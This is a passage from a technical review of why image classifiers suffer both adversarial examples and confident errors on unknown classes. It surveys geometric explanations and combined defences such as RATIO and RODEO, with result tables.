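The last two rows list only the classes whose samples people could recognise. Within each of these networks, the recognisable classes had the fewest dimensions. Differences in training between networks cannot explain this pattern. But even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of photographs, and the main directions in which their samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

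### What the measurements leave open

The headline figures depend heavily on the starting noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the two ordinary classifiers. If a tiny change is enough to reach the class, the samples keep the dimension of the noise, and the high participation ratio mostly reflects how close the class is to every starting image. That closeness is an important finding, but because the dimension depends on the distance, some correlation between the two is built in.

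The comparison with people is also uneven, because it includes every input the network accepts but only the photographs that people accept. People would also recognise a photograph of a cat with a little noise added in any direction. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. Every non-empty confident set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks. The sets differ in how far they extend in each direction.

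The classes cannot all fill nearly all of the cube, because only one class can have more than 90 per cent confidence at any given input. The ten high-confidence sets therefore cannot overlap, and each fills at most a tenth of the cube on average.

A fixed confidence threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give CIFAR-10 test images at least 95 per cent confidence, but robust networks give correctly classified images only 60 to 70 per cent. For a robust network, a 90 per cent threshold excludes many genuine photographs and selects unusually strong examples of the class.

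The results from the 18 networks also cannot establish whether lower dimension makes a network more robust. Adversarial training penalises small changes to an image that push it into a wrong class. It would therefore move the confident sets away from the starting images and lower their measured dimension, even if dimension had no effect on robustness. To test for such an effect, someone would have to shrink the sets by another method and check whether the network became more robust.

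The explanation also covers only part of the open-set problem. It accounts for fooling images and for how easily Sehwag and colleagues attacked unknown inputs. But an input can be close to a confident set without being inside it, and the average confidence of those unknown inputs was far below 90 per cent before the attack. In the toy example, a confident set that passes close to everything explains why a small change can make the network confidently label the spoon a "cat", but not why the network already gave the unaltered tiger that label with confidence.

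### Boundaries that tilt away from the data

Other explanations concern the decision boundaries instead of the size of the confident sets. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that images hardly vary in some directions of pixel space, so a boundary can tilt along such a direction without changing the label of any ordinary image.

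Suppose that images have only two coordinates, with all cats at (−1, 0) and all lorries at (1, 0). A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is always right and has a margin of 1. One that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ is also always right, but its boundary is tilted, which reduces its margin to 1/√101, or about 0.1. An attacker can change its output with a perturbation about a tenth as long, almost entirely along the second coordinate, which is the same for both classes.

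Tanay and Griffin found this kind of tilting in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They varied the regularisation, a setting that discourages a close fit to the training data. With strong regularisation, the weight vector was within about 4 degrees of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle reached about 83 degrees. The classifier then fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and much smaller, noise-like changes could fool it.

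They also tested whether more pixels make the problem worse, as the usual linear explanation suggested. Enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels multiplied the number of dimensions by more than 50. The change needed to fool the classifier on 99 per cent of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image's width, and remained just as visible.

Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that deep networks overfit in a similar way to linear classifiers, through some nonlinear form of tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. Prach and Lampert found that networks can classify CIFAR-10 images from directions with very little variation. This is consistent with tilting, but it does not show that overfitting is the cause.

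The tilting explanation predicts some confident errors on unknowns. In the two-coordinate example, every training image has a score of −1 or 1. An unknown at (0.2, 3) has a score of 30.2, so the classifier labels it "lorry" with far more confidence than it has for any training image of a lorry. The same would apply to other unknowns that vary in directions where the known classes do not. But Kang and colleagues found that the features of unusual inputs lie less in the directions that the next layer's weights use most, which works against this effect in practice.

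### Dimples around the data manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, apply a related idea to deep networks. In their model, natural images form a thin sheet inside a much larger space. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole sheet, and later it develops shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. A short step straight up or down from the sheet then changes the label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, also stress how many directions lead off a low-dimensional data manifold.

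The two phases are visible in small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first passes through the data and then fluctuated. Shamir and colleagues studied real images by approximating the manifold with autoencoders and splitting each attack into parts along and perpendicular to it. The table gives the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of the part along the manifold. The last column shows how much longer an attack had to be when it could move only along the manifold.

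| Dataset | Random perturbation | Attack | Extra length needed along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks were mostly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is almost any random direction, because the manifold has so few dimensions. The attacks were more perpendicular than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. The last column adds little independent evidence. Attacks confined to the manifold were longer by about the ratio in the middle column, as they would have to be if the network is roughly linear near an image. A network no more sensitive to perpendicular directions than to others would have given broadly similar results, except on MNIST, where the attacks were more aligned with the manifold than chance would predict.

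Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide better support from an artificial visual task with a known manifold. Restricting attacks to the manifold removed 90 per cent of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were close to the true boundary between the classes. These results suggest that adversarial examples on the manifold were a minority in this task, though they raise a separate question about generalisation. Shamir and colleagues leave open why the same perturbation often fools several different networks.

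The dimpled manifold model predicts fooling images, because it places "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" above and below the sheet, and the network assigns these to its classes although they look like nothing recognizable. Ordinary photographs of unknown classes, however, are natural images and so lie on or near the sheet. The boundary runs close to the sheet everywhere and bends away only around training examples, so the model seems to predict that most unknown photographs lie near a boundary and that the network classifies them with modest confidence.

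### Errors close to most points

A third group of explanations depends on the geometry of high-dimensional space rather than on how a network learns. In many dimensions, even a small set of errors can be close to most points, an effect known as concentration of measure. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to decide which sphere a point is on.

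"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network trained to distinguish two concentric spheres using 50 million different points. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. Because the training points never repeated, overfitting to a fixed training set cannot explain these errors.

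Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors at roughly this distance are unavoidable unless the error rate is extremely low. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top 1 − p of a bell curve. An error rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million raises it only to about 0.23. The best possible arrangement puts all the errors in a cap at one end of the sphere, but in 500 dimensions even a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

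Photographs are not uniform on a sphere, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked at noisy versions of real images instead. If the boundary near an image is flat, and the classifier gets a share μ of its noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. With σ = 0.1 and a 1 per cent error rate, the distance is 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are themselves about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far.

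Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images came close to this prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds whatever the shape of a classifier's boundary. It shows that, for at least half of the noisy copies, the nearest error is no farther away than the distance given by the formula.

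These results explain why small attacks work once a network makes some errors on noisy images, but not why it makes those errors, which people mostly avoid. Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simpler network, suited to the shape of the spheres, had no adversarial examples after training with unlimited data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

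Neither theorem applies to unknowns, because both concern points from a known distribution with known correct labels. But the sphere network, which had adversarial examples, also made confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs far from its data. It assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1.

Concentration of measure also supports part of Salvatore and colleagues' argument. After a change of coordinates, the theorem that Ford and colleagues used applies to the cube of all possible images. It implies that if a set fills 1 per cent of the cube, at least half of the cube's points lie within 0.93 of that set, however many pixels the images have. A confident set can therefore be close to most noise images without filling much of the cube. The set may still be far from photographs, because they make up a negligible share of the cube.

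### Patterns that people do not use

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data. As Crawford and colleagues describe the theory, a pattern is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for relying on patterns that are both useful and non-robust, even if people never notice them.

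The main evidence comes from a training set that appears to be mislabelled. The experimenters perturb each training image so that a network assigns it to another class, then relabel it with that class. A picture that people see as a cat might now have the label "lorry". A second network, trained only on these pictures, still classifies many ordinary test images correctly. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result, even when every class took the label of the next class on the list, so that a network relying on the visible content would consistently choose the wrong class. The perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary images.

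Shamir and colleagues explain the result without assuming two kinds of pattern. Suppose the cats are at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes beneath them at −1. The attack moves them down to −2, on the lorry side. The second network has to label these moved points "lorry", so its boundary passes just above them, at about −1, close to the first network's. It therefore classifies the original cats correctly. The experiment is consistent with both explanations.

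A related test gave less support to the theory of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set meant to contain only robust patterns, and found that ordinary training on it produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with attacks of 8/255, the network was only 2.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one. They found that the training images still contained non-robust patterns, which would explain the gap.

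This theory extends more naturally to unknowns than the previous one. If a network recognises lorries partly by faint textures, it can label anything with those textures a lorry, even if it has no wheels. A fooling image could consist of little more than such textures. The theory doesn't predict how often an unaltered photograph of an unknown class would contain enough of them to be mislabelled, but the weak average response to unknowns suggests that most don't. Salvatore and colleagues object that a network that merely ignored certain patterns would not have such a compressed confident set, but the starting noise influenced their measurements, which weakens this argument.

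### Concepts that share directions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for the cause in how networks store information. They use "feature" for a property that a network represents as a direction in its activations, such as "has fur". We call such a property a "concept" here, because "feature" means a single coordinate elsewhere in this reference. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most concepts are absent from most images, the layer can represent many more than 20 concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

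The drawback is interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates the others that overlap with it. Suppose a concept overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If an attacker activates all 50 by 0.1, choosing each sign so that the effects add up, the first concept's reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though that concept is absent. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change is only 0.07.

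Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 concepts into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the concepts rarer, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. Superposition and vulnerability therefore affected each other, a two-way effect that the comparison of 18 networks could not show for dimension.

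Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, because they had no way to change superposition directly in such a network and then test its robustness. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating overlapping concepts, reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also increased the average number of active concepts from 126 to 351.

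Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by controlling how many dimensions a network had for its classes. In an artificial task with a known correct answer for every input, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the network had one dimension per class. Attacks succeeded when it had fewer dimensions than classes. They also closely matched the theoretically best perturbation, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence because the network was linear, and the best perturbation for any linear network is its gradient, which the attack follows by design.

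The results on the artificial task may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data forced different networks to arrange the classes in the same way, 98 per cent of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with only 5 per cent when the data allowed different arrangements.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers. An attack that makes a network classify a lorry as a car also changes the logits of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. They tried to predict these changes from the overlap between the classes' weight vectors. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has hundreds. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularisation, can reduce the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. When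 that number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with non-robust features. In a small network with 30 strong concepts and 70 faint ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 faint ones at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 70 at the two highest levels. However, this result depends on an extreme contrast in amplitude. The faint concepts had a thirtieth of the amplitude of the strong ones, so losing one adds only about a 900th as much to the squared error.

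None of these three papers tests unknown classes. An unfamiliar photograph might activate a combination of concepts that never occurred in training, and the overlaps between those concepts could add up to a confident wrong label. But without an attacker choosing their signs, the overlaps' contributions should mostly cancel, as they do for random noise. Superposition would therefore better explain why unknown inputs are easy to attack than why some get high confidence without an attack.

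### Attacks of more than one kind

A single cause is also less likely if adversarial examples themselves have several causes. Crawford and colleagues distinguish examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular network. The evidence includes a variant of the mislabelled training set, made with attacks that fool one network but not its independently trained copies. A new network trained on these relabelled images no longer learns to classify ordinary ones, so the perturbations apparently contain nothing that helps with the original task.

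The two kinds also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly, protected mainly against the blind spots. Adversarial training helped against both when the changes to the input were small. On CIFAR-10, most successful attacks on an adversarially trained network exploited predictive patterns only once those changes reached about 32/255. Crawford and colleagues expect many real attacks to be mixtures of the two.

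Blind spots are unlikely to explain many confident errors on unknowns, because they seem narrow and an unaltered photograph would rarely fall into one by chance. Predictive patterns are a better candidate for a shared cause, because independently trained networks learn many of the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images fit this explanation, since a second AlexNet gave most of them the same label as the first had.

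## Does training against one failure reduce the other?

If the two failures share a cause, a remedy for one should also help with the other. Training experiments test this more directly than comparisons of existing networks, because experimenters change one part of the training and then measure both failures. However, a remedy can help with both even if they have different causes, for instance by giving the network more images to learn from. In practice, Karunanayake and colleagues argue, a single defence against both would be simpler to secure and maintain than two.

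### Outliers, attacks and both together

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several combinations of the two remedies:

- Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them.
- Adversarial training uses attacked known images with their correct labels.
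- ACET attacks the outliers instead, and trains the network to stay uncertain about them even then.
- RATIO, their own method, combines adversarial training with ACET.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The table gives accuracy on known images before and after attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. It also gives the AUROC for separating known images from unknowns, before and after attacks of length 1 on the unknowns. The numbers after two of the method names are the attack lengths used on known images in training.

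| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC, unknowns | AUROC, attacked unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |
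| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Neither outlier exposure nor adversarial training, in its plain form, reduced the failure that the other targets. Outlier exposure made unaltered unknowns easier to detect but did not protect known images against attacks. Adversarial training did protect them, but it made unaltered unknowns harder to detect.

Resistance to small changes did carry over between known and unknown images. The network trained with ACET classified 52.3 per cent of attacked known images correctly, although ACET never attacked a known image during training. Adversarial training raised the AUROC for attacked unknowns from 1.6 to as much as 57.4 per cent without using any unknowns. This suggests that the shared weakness is sensitivity to small changes, whatever the image shows. Confidence on unaltered unknowns seems to be a partly separate problem.

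Augustin and colleagues explain the ACET result by arguing that a network that learns not to let irrelevant patterns affect its confidence on outliers also becomes somewhat less sensitive to those patterns in known images. The effect varied greatly between datasets. ACET's accuracy under attack was 28.8 per cent on house numbers but only 6.2 per cent on Restricted ImageNet, where the attacks had a length of 3.5. The CIFAR-10 comparison is slightly uneven because ACET used a smaller network there than the other methods did.

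### A class for everything else

Accuracy under attack doesn't count rejecting an altered image as a success, so outlier exposure could have some benefit despite its score of zero. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, counted rejections separately. They gave each classifier an extra "dustbin" class and trained it on unaltered outliers. The outliers were 10,000 images of printed letters for a digit classifier and 30,000 CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, excluding the CIFAR-100 groups that most resembled CIFAR-10 classes.

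The augmented networks put more than 95 per cent of new outliers in the dustbin. Abbasi and Gagné then tested them on known images altered by a single gradient step computed on a different network.

| Network | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 35% | – | 65% |
| Digits, with dustbin | 19% | 65% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 52% | – | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, with dustbin | 45% | 30% | 25% |

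The network with the dustbin made fewer errors because it rejected many of the images that the ordinary network had misclassified, but it also rejected some that the ordinary network had classified correctly. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90.5 to 88.6 per cent.

Abbasi and Gagné also attacked the augmented networks directly, using two gradient steps. The success rate of the untargeted attack fell from 92 to 37 per cent on digits and from 89 to 49 per cent on CIFAR-10. But the attack was not designed to avoid the dustbin class, and any image classified there counted as a failed attack. Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rate, though with larger changes to the image. Their results show that training on unknowns can stop weak attacks, but not whether it would stop an attacker who adapts to the extra class.

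### Tent-shaped units

A different approach changes the network's units instead of its training data. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, treat each unit as a small classifier that recognises some pattern. A ReLU unit responds ever more strongly as its input grows, even far beyond any value in training, so its open space risk has no limit. They replaced it with a tent:

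f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|)

With δ = 1, an input of 0.4 gives 0.6 and an input of 3 gives 0, whereas a ReLU would return the 3 unchanged. The network learns δ, and a penalty during training keeps it small.

Rozsa and Boult argue that an adversarial example is in open space even though it is close to a training image, because it is far from the training images of the class the network assigns it. This is true in pixel space, but in feature space some attacks move images in among genuine members of the wrong class, where limiting open space risk would not help.

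They tested six standard attacks using a public toolbox's default settings, except for the size limits and step sizes on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their best tent networks averaged 91.8 per cent accuracy on digits and 73.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.8 and 41.8 per cent for adversarially trained networks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the tent network was 85.3 per cent accurate, compared with 95.6 per cent for an ordinary network.

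The tent network's robustness is probably much smaller than these averages suggest. Its whole advantage on digits comes from one attack, DeepFool, against which it scored 92.9 per cent and the adversarially trained network 2.1 per cent. Without DeepFool, both average just under 92 per cent. DeepFool has no size limit, so it should eventually fool almost any classifier. Its failure against the tent network suggests that the attack got stuck, perhaps because a tent is flat outside its range and leaves no gradient to follow.

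Two other results also suggest that the attacks understated the tent network's vulnerability. Images made by single-step attacks on an ordinary digit network reduced the tent network's accuracy to 73.9 per cent, while the same attack on the tent network itself reduced it only to 87.6 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge of the tent network could have used the first set of images. On CIFAR-10, the tent network scored 84.6 per cent against multi-step attacks of about 8/255, compared with 70.69 per cent for the best model that *Auto-ART* tested in 2026. None of the attacks was adapted to the tents, and Rozsa and Boult did not measure how well the network rejected unknown classes.

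### Filling the empty space

Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, trace both problems to the lack of data in most of pixel space. Training examples do not determine the decision boundary there, so it can pass close to the known classes without causing errors on ordinary images. A large network has enough spare parameters to learn many such boundaries.

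To test this idea, they made unlabelled points by adding strong Gaussian noise to training images, with the scale set by the mean distance between pairs of images. For each labelled or unlabelled point ψ, they also made several close neighbours ψ′ and penalised the slope of the network's output f between them:

‖f(ψ′) − f(ψ)‖ / ‖ψ′ − ψ‖

The penalty favours outputs that change slowly, even far from the data. The table gives the results of a standard multi-step attack, with an attack size that differed between datasets. The results include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

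| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with method | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.02% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 84.0% | 1.5% | 43.6% |
| Imagenette | 87.2% | 84.9% | 0.01% | 0.55% |

Imagenette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The method produced a large gain only on CIFAR-10, where it also reduced ordinary accuracy by seven points. The attacks were not designed to defeat the method.

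These figures combine the effects of the noisy points and the penalty. To separate the two, Paknezhad and colleagues applied a stronger penalty with and without the noisy points. Adding the points increased the average distance to the decision boundary from 3.56 to 3.98 per cent of the image's length on CIFAR-10 and from 2.57 to 2.73 per cent on Imagenette. Filling the empty space therefore helped on photographs, but the penalty provided most of the protection.

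The evidence on unknown classes is weaker. When Paknezhad and colleagues gave Imagenette pictures to networks trained on digits or CIFAR-10, the regularised networks spread their predictions more evenly over the classes than ordinary networks did. But a penalty that flattens the output everywhere may also lower confidence on known images, and they did not report whether known and unknown images became easier to separate. Imagenette also includes a breed of dog and garbage trucks, which overlap with CIFAR-10's dog and truck classes.

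### Robust networks and unaltered unknowns

Other studies confirm that adversarial training tends to make ordinary unknowns harder to detect. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) reports that detection on CIFAR-10 became severely worse after training against attacks of size 8/255, although the same training made the whole system harder to attack. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, known images were clearly separate from unknown ones before adversarial training but not after.

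The effect of adversarial training on detection depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared eight adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and found little change in detection after training against very small perturbations. When the training perturbations had a Euclidean budget of 1, the detection error of softmax confidence was 15.32 per cent higher than in an ordinary network.

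*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the largest comparison so far, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The original version had an accuracy of 76.19 per cent. Among networks up to that level, most of them adversarially trained, lower accuracy tended to go with worse detection of unknowns (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), because some modern training recipes improve accuracy while making unknowns harder to detect.

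Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits. Predictions for known images then become less confident and closer to those for unknown images. This would explain why, in the less accurate networks, confidence-based scores lost the most detection performance, while distance to the nearest training features lost less. It also explains how robust networks can have smaller perceptual manifolds without detecting unknowns better, since a network can become less confident about all images without ranking known ones further above unknown ones.

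Robustness does not extend to every altered input either. Borji found almost no correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to large changes that leave the label unchanged.

### Protection that fades with distance

The attacks on noise and unfamiliar photographs suggested that adversarial training protects a network mainly on inputs close to its training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect among ordinary test images in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019). They measured each image's average distance in feature space to its nearest training images, usually five, and attacked only test images that an adversarially trained network had classified correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures, attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training data. The trend was the same whether the features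 came from an ordinary or a robust network.

Distance need not be the cause, since images far from the training data may be harder to classify for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues moved the test images themselves by changing the contrast and background brightness of handwritten digits, which barely affected the network's accuracy. The table gives their settings on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the last column, the limit on the attack is reduced in proportion to the contrast.

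| Background | Digit | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, scaled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The second and third rows have the same contrast, but the slightly brighter background made scaled attacks more than five times as successful. The network's robustness apparently depended on a nearly black background. People could still read the digits easily, and the network still classified them correctly when they weren't attacked.

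Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots and say that they lie slightly outside the training data. But the altered digits were almost the same distance from the training features as the originals, so a distance test could not reliably identify them. Distance predicted some of the variation in robustness among ordinary test images, but it barely changed when the alteration removed nearly all protection.

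Unknown classes are a harder test of the same limitation. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) trained networks on six CIFAR-10 classes, held out the other four as unknowns, and used OpenMax to reject them. They attacked images from both the known and unknown classes with five gradient steps.

| Network | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, unknowns |
|---|---|---|
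| Ordinary, no attack | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Adversarially trained, attacked | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Shao and colleagues' network, attacked | 72.8% | 69.6% |

Adversarial training recovered about 73 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack, but only 53 per cent of the lost AUROC. In a separate test with unfamiliar ImageNet and LSUN pictures, a combined score for classification and rejection was between 76 and 82 per cent before the attack and below 8 per cent after it. Adversarial training restored it to only about 35 per cent.

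Shao and colleagues' network filters noise out of the features, reconstructs the clean image from them, and learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated. They added the last two tasks so that the features would keep information that a pure classifier discards. The gains over plain adversarial training were modest. The attacks targeted the class label rather than OpenMax's rejection score, so an attack on that score might do more damage.

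*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) gives the same explanation for the weakness of adversarially trained detectors. They are trained only on examples from the known classes, so a small change can still move an image across the boundary between known and unknown.

### Training against both

If the protection is local, the obvious remedy is to train on attacked images from both sides. RATIO does this by minimising

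E_known [ max L(y, f(x + δ)) ] + λ E_outliers [ max L(uniform, f(x + δ)) ]

L is the classification loss, E is an average over images, and each maximum is taken over the allowed perturbations δ. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises any perturbation that makes the network confident about an outlier.

On CIFAR-10, RATIO kept ordinary detection as good as it was without adversarial training. Its networks were also more robust on known images than purely adversarially trained ones. With the smaller training attack, accuracy under attack rose from 65.0 to 70.5 per cent. The gain was similar on Restricted ImageNet, from 36.7 to 43.0 per cent, but less than two points on house numbers.

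Training on unknowns does improve robustness to attacks on known images here, but the two failures may not need a shared geometric cause to explain this. Augustin and colleagues point out that RATIO trains the network on more images, which reduces the overfitting common in adversarial training. Both loss terms also train the network to keep its output constant under small changes to the input.

Adding a small number of outliers to adversarial training can make attacks on unknown inputs much less successful. When Sehwag and colleagues added 5,000 ImageNet pictures to the adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet unknowns fell from 44.9 to 7.4 per cent, with only a small effect on known images. Attacks starting from other unfamiliar datasets also succeeded less often, especially when the added pictures came from varied collections of photographs.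 *HALO* (2025) illustrates the need for both terms with a two-dimensional example. Ordinary training with outliers gave perfect classification and detection, but attacks could still push some points across both boundaries.

### Why the choice of outliers matters

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, offer a theorem on which outliers to use. Suppose that known inputs form a round Gaussian cluster at the origin, with a standard deviation of 1. The outliers in the test form an identical cluster around a, and those used in training form one around a′. The most robust boundary that training can find lies halfway between the origin and a′. Under attacks of length ε, the two error rates are

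known inputs rejected: 1 − Φ(‖a′‖/2 − ε)

outliers accepted: 1 − Φ(‖a‖ cos θ − ‖a′‖/2 − ε)

Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t standard deviations, and θ is the angle between a and a′. In one example, ε is 0.5 and the test cluster is 4 units away, in the same direction as the training outliers. If the training outliers are also 4 units away, both error rates are 6.7 per cent. If the training outliers are 8 units away, the boundary moves to the centre of the test cluster. The detector then rejects almost no known inputs, but it accepts 69 per cent of the attacked outliers.

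The theorem assumes that the training outliers are at least as far away as the test outliers and that ε is small. It also holds with ε = 0, so it explains why near outliers help in general, but not why they help against attacks in particular. A second theorem, on diversity, shows that a detector trained on a single cluster of outliers can miss an equally distant cluster on the opposite side. In an idealised case with very tight clusters, training on outliers spread over a whole sphere removes this weakness.

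RODEO generates varied outliers that are close to the known classes. It finds words related to a known label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damaged versions, such as "broken screw". An image generator then partly overwrites a known image with noise and rebuilds it to match the new description. Mirzaei and colleagues discard the results that still look like the known class, then train a classifier on attacked versions of the known images and the outliers, with an extra class for the outliers.

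The experiments compared sources of outliers in a task with one known class at a time. The attacks took 1,000 steps, changed each pixel by up to 8/255, and targeted the detector's score for both known and unknown images.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, AUROC | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 60.1% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet pictures | 87.3% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 42.8% |
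| Generated by RODEO | 87.4% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 94.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ImageNet pictures worked almost as well as the generated ones because they resemble the known images. The generator made a large difference on digits, which look nothing like ImageNet. The poor result for Gaussian noise is also a reason to expect less from the data-sparsity approach for detection, although that approach uses noisy copies of known images instead of pure noise.

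Mirzaei and colleagues also compared complete methods, treating either all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known or six classes as known and four as unknown. ALOE and ATD are earlier methods that combine outliers with adversarial training.

| Method | Unfamiliar datasets | Same, attacked | Four unknown classes | Same, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer, softmax confidence | 99.5% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.6% |
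| Adversarial training, no outliers | 80.5% | 18.9% | 65.2% | 20.6% |
| ALOE | 97.8% | 5.0% | 52.4% | 25.6% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 69.1% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| RODEO | 93.2% | 69.5% | 79.6% | 62.7% |

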